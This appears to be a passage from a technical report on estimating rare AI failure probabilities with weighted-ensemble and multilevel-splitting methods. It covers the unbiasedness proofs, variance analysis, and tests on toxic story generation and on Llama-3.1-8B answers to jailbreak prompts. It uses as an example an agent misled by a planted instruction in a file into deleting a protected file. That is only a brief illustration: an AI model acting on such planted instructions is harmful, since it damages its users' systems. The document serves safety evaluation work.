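In the misleading-file example, suppose there are 100 runs and one checkpoint just after the agent reads the file. About 90 runs have read the clean file and 10 the misleading one, so the two groups have weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If each group gets 50 runs, each clean-file run has a weight of 0.9/50 = 0.018 and each misleading-file run has a weight of 0.1/50 = 0.002. On average, 0.5 of the clean-file runs and 20 of the misleading-file runs then fail. The estimate is 0.5 × 0.018 + 20 × 0.002 = 0.049, which is correct. Direct sampling would have produced an average of only 4.9 failures from the same number of runs.

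The procedure also estimates prefix committors. Liu and colleagues add up the weights of a run's failed descendants and divide by the run's weight before the draw. For example, if a misleading-file run has a weight of 0.01 before the draw, and the draw makes five copies with a weight of 0.002 each, two of which fail, the estimate is 0.004/0.01 = 0.40. These estimates are unbiased but very noisy, because a run that the draw drops gets an estimate of zero.

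### Why a poor score leaves the estimate unbiased

Suppose a run has weight *w* in a group with total weight *W*, and the group will have *n* runs. Each draw picks this run with probability *w*/*W* and gives the copy a weight of *W*/*n*. The expected total weight of its copies is therefore

*n* × (*w*/*W*) × (*W*/*n*) = *w*.

The draw may copy the run many times or drop it, but it preserves the run's weight on average. Each copy has the same full history as the original, so it has the same prefix committor. Between checkpoints, the one-step rule keeps each run's expected committor constant. The sum of weight times committor over all runs therefore has the same expected value at every stage. At the start, this sum is the failure probability we want, and at the end it is the total weight of the failed runs.

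This argument doesn't use the score, so the estimate would still be right on average if we grouped the runs at random or by the first letter of the agent's last message. We could also change the score during the procedure, as long as the grouping and the numbers of copies depend only on what has happened so far. Liu and colleagues credit the general result to earlier work, including a 2010 proof by Zhang, Jasnow and Zuckerman that doesn't require the underlying process to be Markovian.

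Adaptive multilevel splitting chooses its levels from the runs. It first completes *n* runs and records the highest score each one reached. It then discards the run with the lowest maximum, copies another run up to the point where that run first exceeded the discarded maximum, and generates a new ending from there. If it discards one of 100 runs per round and needs 690 rounds before every run gets past the last level, the probability of getting past that level is about 0.99<sup>690</sup>, or 0.001. Multiplying this by the share of the final runs that failed gives the failure probability.

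In *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2018) prove that this estimate is unbiased for any score, any number of runs and any minimum number of replacements per round. The result also covers other quantities that depend on the whole run, and it has several conditions:

- The process moves in discrete steps and is Markovian in the state that the algorithm copies. An agent's full history satisfies this.
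- New endings use random numbers that are independent of everything before them.
- Whether a run has failed or ended safely by a given step depends only on what has happened up to that step.
- The algorithm handles ties correctly. If three of 100 runs share the lowest maximum, it must discard all three and multiply the estimate by 0.97, not 0.99.

The last condition is easy to violate with agents, because many runs will tie if a model rates their risk from 1 to 10.

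### How the score affects the variance

A poor score wastes runs. For a large number of runs, the variance of the weighted-ensemble estimate is about σ²/*N*, where Liu and colleagues derive

σ² = *U*₀ + Σ (π<sub>g</sub>²/α<sub>g</sub>)(*U*<sub>g</sub> + *V*<sub>g</sub>), summed over the groups at every checkpoint.

Here π<sub>g</sub> is the share of ordinary runs that belong to group *g*, and α<sub>g</sub> is the share of the *N* runs the method gives it. The propagation term *U*<sub>g</sub> measures how much the committor will change by chance before the next checkpoint, as the variance of its next value given the run's history, averaged over the group. *U*₀ is the same quantity for the first stretch of the run. The within-group term *V*<sub>g</sub> is the variance of the committors in the group at the checkpoint.

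If every run in a group has the same committor, *V*<sub>g</sub> is zero, because it doesn't matter which of them the draw copies and which it drops. Grouping by the committor therefore removes the second term. To do this, the score only has to put runs with similar committors together, so a probe doesn't need to be calibrated.

In the misleading-file example, *U*₀ is 0.0137, the variance of the committors calculated earlier. If we group by file type and give each group half the runs, the clean-file group contributes (0.81/0.5) × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0160 and the misleading-file group contributes (0.01/0.5) × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.0048. Adding *U*₀ gives a total of 0.0345. The table compares this with other choices, using values calculated here from the formula.

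| Method | First stretch | Propagation after the checkpoint | Within groups | σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 0.0137 | 0.0329 | 0 | 0.0466 |
| Grouping by file type | 0.0137 | 0.0208 | 0 | 0.0345 |
| One group for all runs | 0.0137 | 0.0329 | 0.0137 | 0.0603 |
| Grouping by an irrelevant feature that 10% of runs have | 0.0137 | 0.0540 | 0.0225 | 0.0901 |

With one group, the draw copies some runs and drops others arbitrarily, which adds noise. An irrelevant feature is worse, because the method gives half its runs to a tenth of the histories without gaining useful information. Liu and colleagues prove that under equal allocation, splitting a group this way increases the variance unless its two parts are equally common. More groups help only if they separate the committors well enough. For doubling the number of groups to help, it must cut the sum of π<sub>g</sub>²(*U*<sub>g</sub>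 + *V*<sub>g</sub>) by more than half.

Equal allocation is close to the best choice in this example. The best allocation gives 35% of the runs to the misleading-file group and reduces σ² only to 0.0329.

Even with perfect grouping, the variance is only 26% lower than with direct sampling, because failures in this example are common. If instead 1% of runs read a misleading file, 4% of those fail, and no other runs fail, the failure probability is 0.0004 and grouping by file type reduces the variance by a factor of 17.

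*Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithms in an Idealized Case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) shows how large the gain over direct sampling could be under ideal conditions. It assumes that the algorithm can draw independent new runs from those that exceed any given level, and that no two runs tie. To estimate the probability *p* of an event with relative error ε, the algorithm needs about ((ln *p*)² − ln *p*)/ε² draws, not counting the computation for sorting. For *p* = 0.0000124 and an error of 10%, this is about 13,900 draws, compared with 8.1 million for direct sampling.

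An agent's risk may not rise gradually enough for splitting to help. If a failure depends on one improbable token, and every history before that token has the same committor, no run is a better candidate for copying than any other, so splitting has no advantage however good the score is.

### A test on toxic stories

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues used TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They prompted it with the start of a story about a girl who finds a huge cabinet in the living room, and estimated the probability that a classifier would rate the resulting story as toxic. Direct sampling of 1,048,576 stories gave a reference value of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Each run of weighted ensemble used 14,336 stories, and they repeated it with 40 random seeds.

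They tried three ways of grouping the stories. The first used the classifier's score for the unfinished story, and the second was random. The third grouped stories with similar activation vectors up to the eighth checkpoint and used the classifier's score after that, because a story's first few words may show little sign of how it will end. None required training a new model.

The table gives estimates in units of 10⁻⁵. The gain is the variance of direct sampling divided by that of weighted ensemble for the same number of stories, so a gain below 1 means direct sampling would have been better. The last row was calculated for this report from the reference value.

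| Grouping | Mean estimate | Standard deviation between repeats | Repeats with an estimate of zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial-output score | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Random | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Activations: layer 4, averaged over tokens | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Activations: layer 3 and the final layer combined | 1.25 | 2.07 | 5.9% | 2.02 |
| Activations: layer 3, latest token | 1.19 | 2.93 | 8.8% | 1.01 |
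| Direct sampling | 1.24 | 2.94 | 84% | 1 |

The best grouping is therefore equivalent to taking about twice as many direct samples, far below the factor of several hundred in the idealised case. Even this estimate may be too high, because the table shows selected configurations from a larger set. One of the three activation-based groupings was no better than direct sampling.

Liu and colleagues also estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B gives harmful answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training. They used 1,024 samples per estimate and five seeds. For the three harm categories in their main table, the activation-based estimates differed from the reference by 14% to 26%, less than the other methods' estimates did. But these failures were much more common, at 0.25% to 3.8%. Direct sampling with 1,024 answers would have had a standard deviation of 0.0050 for disinformation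 and 0.0060 for hate and harassment, compared with reported spreads of 0.0052 and 0.0076 for weighted ensemble. Weighted ensemble had a clearly smaller spread only for illegal goods, the rarest category (0.0007 against 0.0016). Five repeats are too few to measure these spreads well.

All of these experiments generate text from one fixed prompt at a time, with no tools and no environment to restore. To estimate a failure rate across many tasks, we could start each run from a randomly drawn task, because the unbiasedness result also holds for random starting points.

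Another limitation is the need for access to the model's activations, which outsiders usually lack for commercial models. Liu and colleagues suggest using the partial-output score or a separate text-embedding model instead. The estimate would remain unbiased, but the partial-output score did worse than direct sampling on the toxic-story prompt.

### How an unbiased estimate can be 50% too high

The average for the partial-output score is 50% above the reference, but this isn't evidence of bias. The standard deviation between repeats is 4.79 × 10⁻⁵, so the average of 40 repeats has a standard error of 0.76 × 10⁻⁵. The reference is based on only 13 toxic stories, so it has a standard error of 0.34 × 10⁻⁵. The difference of 0.62 × 10⁻⁵ is about three-quarters of the combined standard error.

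By the same reasoning, the 1% error of the second activation-based grouping is partly luck, since its average has a standard error of 26% of the reference value. The errors of the averages therefore can't rank the methods. The standard deviations are more informative, though they are also uncertain. With random grouping, only three or four repeats found any toxic story, so those few determine both the average and the gain of 0.18. (The shares of zero estimates for weighted ensemble are all multiples of 1/34, so they may come from 34 repeats instead of 40.)

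With the partial-output score, 97% of the finished stories were toxic, yet the estimate was noisier than direct sampling, probably because the stories had very unequal weights. Suppose one of ten groups contains innocent-looking beginnings and has 90% of the total weight. It gets a tenth of the 14,336 stories, so each story in it has a weight of about 0.00063. If one of these stories turns toxic late, it raises the estimate by about 50 times the true probability. Most repeats contain no such story and give an estimate that is too low, a few give one that is far too high, and only the average over many repeats is right.

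Bréhier and colleagues call this problem "apparent bias" in their 2018 paper. It may also have affected the jailbreak tests, where the estimates from every method in the main table were below the reference for both disinformation and hate and harassment. Five repeats could easily miss the rare high estimates, although a software fault could also explain the low results.

A large number of failures within one repeat can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues report an effective sample size, which is meant to show how many weighted failures contribute to an estimate. Random grouping had the highest value, 4,085, yet it found no failures in 91% of its repeats. Copies of one ancestor share most of their history, so they aren't independent evidence. Repeating the whole procedure measures the error more reliably. Reaching a standard error of 10% would take about 260 repeats with the best grouping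 and about 1,500 with the partial-output score (calculated here).

Bréhier and colleagues also recommend running the algorithm with several scores. The runs all estimate the same probability, so if their confidence intervals don't overlap, there are too few repeats or the software has a bug.

### What does bias the result

The proof requires each copy to have the same full history as the original, so restoring only a label or a summary can bias the estimate. For example, if the summary always drops the misleading instruction, the estimate is 0.01 instead of 0.049.

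Random seeds can also cause bias. Suppose an agent takes each of two risky steps when a random number falls below 0.1, so that it takes both with probability 0.01. If the software resets its random-number generator to the same seed every time it restores a run, an agent that took the first step gets the same low number again and always takes the second, so the estimate is 0.1. Sharing new random numbers among copies wastes effort but doesn't cause bias, because the average over many repeats stays correct.

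Copies also need separate environments. If 50 copies work in the same folder and one of them deletes the protected file, the other 49 can no longer delete it, so the estimate is too low. The estimate can also be too high, because edits by one copy can make another copy's tests fail and push it towards a risky workaround.

Rules for when to stop sampling can bias an estimate even if every run is correct. Suppose an evaluator samples directly until the first failure and reports one divided by the number of runs. If the true probability is 0.001, the reported estimate averages 0.0069. Discarding repeats with no failures would also make the average too high, by a factor of about six with 14,336 direct samples per repeat on the toxic-story prompt (both figures are calculated here). We should therefore choose the number of runs and repeats beforehand and include repeats with no failures in the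 average as zeros.

Splitting estimates how often the final grader flags a run, so the grader's false alarms bias the estimate just as they do in ordinary resampling. People can check the flagged runs and add up the weights of only the failures they confirm, but this doesn't recover failures the grader missed.

### Other ways to make failures common

Importance sampling is an alternative to copying runs. It samples from an altered model that fails more often, then weights each sample to correct for the alteration. An ending with probability 10⁻⁷ under the original model and 10⁻² under the altered one gets a weight of 10⁻⁵. Liu and colleagues compared weighted ensemble with two importance-sampling methods, LMTailRisk, which Angell and colleagues introduced in 2026, and the older Twisted SMC. LMTailRisk repeatedly adjusts the sampling distribution towards outputs with high failure scores.

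On the toxic-story prompt, about 45% of the samples from each method were toxic. LMTailRisk gave an average of 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard deviation of 3.72 × 10⁻⁵, and Twisted SMC gave an average of 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard deviation of 4.31 × 10⁻⁵. The formula that Liu and colleagues use for weighted ensemble gives gains of 0.62 and 0.47 (calculated here), so both methods did worse than direct sampling on this prompt. Another 2026 method, Iterative Unalignment by Yang, Mittal and colleagues, changes the model's weights to make the failure more common, but it isn't in the main comparison.

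An altered model can miss failures it wasn't tuned to produce. To test this, Liu and colleagues reused samples from another story prompt after lowering the toxicity threshold, which raised the reference probability from 4.39 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.89 × 10⁻⁴. LMTailRisk and Twisted SMC underestimated the new probability by about 60%, while the weighted-ensemble averages with activation-based grouping were within about 2% of it. Reusing samples is useful for safety work because people often recognise a new kind of failure only after collecting the runs. Weighted ensemble can reuse its stored runs because the original model generated all of them, though the estimate may be noisy if the old score was unrelated to the new failure.

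Dorman and colleagues (2026) use trajectory sampling, which they adapt from transition path sampling, a method from chemistry. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the method samples whole texts from several distributions, each biased towards the rare event to a different degree, and combines the samples to estimate the event's probability under the original model. Liu and colleagues don't include it in their main comparison, so its efficiency relative to weighted ensemble is unclear.

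A method by Nikita Parulekar and Anqi Liu (2026) applies adaptive multilevel splitting to activation vectors instead of runs. It starts from a distribution over vectors and moves step by step towards those that make the model produce a chosen rare token. The result is an estimate of the token's probability under the starting distribution. This probability equals the failure rate in use only if the distribution matches the vectors that real inputs produce, including the most extreme ones, for which there are few real examples to check against. Some sampled vectors may not correspond to any possible text.

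Even with the right distribution, this method estimates how often the model would produce the token as the input varies. A prefix committor is instead a probability over the chance events that follow a fixed history. Splitting real runs keeps every sample on a path that the agent could take.

### Snapshots and delayed failures in tool-using agents

Copying a story only requires copying its text, but each copy of a tool-using agent also needs its own environment, restored to its state at the checkpoint. If a snapshot takes 2 gigabytes, 14,336 separate snapshots take about 29 terabytes, although copies of the same run can share one until they start changing files. At each checkpoint, the method also can't draw new runs until all the current ones have scores and weights, so one slow test suite can delay thousands of agents.

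These overheads determine how large the gain has to be. Suppose a run takes 20 minutes, and each of ten checkpoints adds 30 seconds for saving and restoring. Each run then takes 25% longer, so splitting saves time only if its gain is above 1.25. Two of the three activation-based groupings for stories would exceed this threshold, but nobody knows what gains to expect for agents.

Runs can differ in length, and a run that ends before the next checkpoint must keep its weight, whether or not it failed. The simplest way to do this is to set it aside and apply the drawing step only to the runs still under way.

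Long delays between the cause of a failure and its first visible sign are harder to deal with. Suppose an agent reads the misleading file at step 5 but doesn't act on it until step 95, and its progress score shows no sign of this in between. If the method redraws all the runs as one group at ten checkpoints during the delay, each redraw adds 0.0137 to σ². The total rises from 0.0466 to 0.184, about four times the variance of direct sampling (calculated here). The redraws may also, by chance, eliminate every run that had read the misleading file.

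A score that includes a record of the cause avoids this. If the software flags every run that has read an untrusted file and keeps the flag until the run ends, flagged and unflagged runs stay in separate groups and neither group can disappear. An activation probe might do the same without anyone having to choose a flag in advance, if the activations still contain a trace of the instruction ninety steps later. When no such signal is available, it is better to redraw less often, or to wait until the score starts to distinguish the runs before redrawing.
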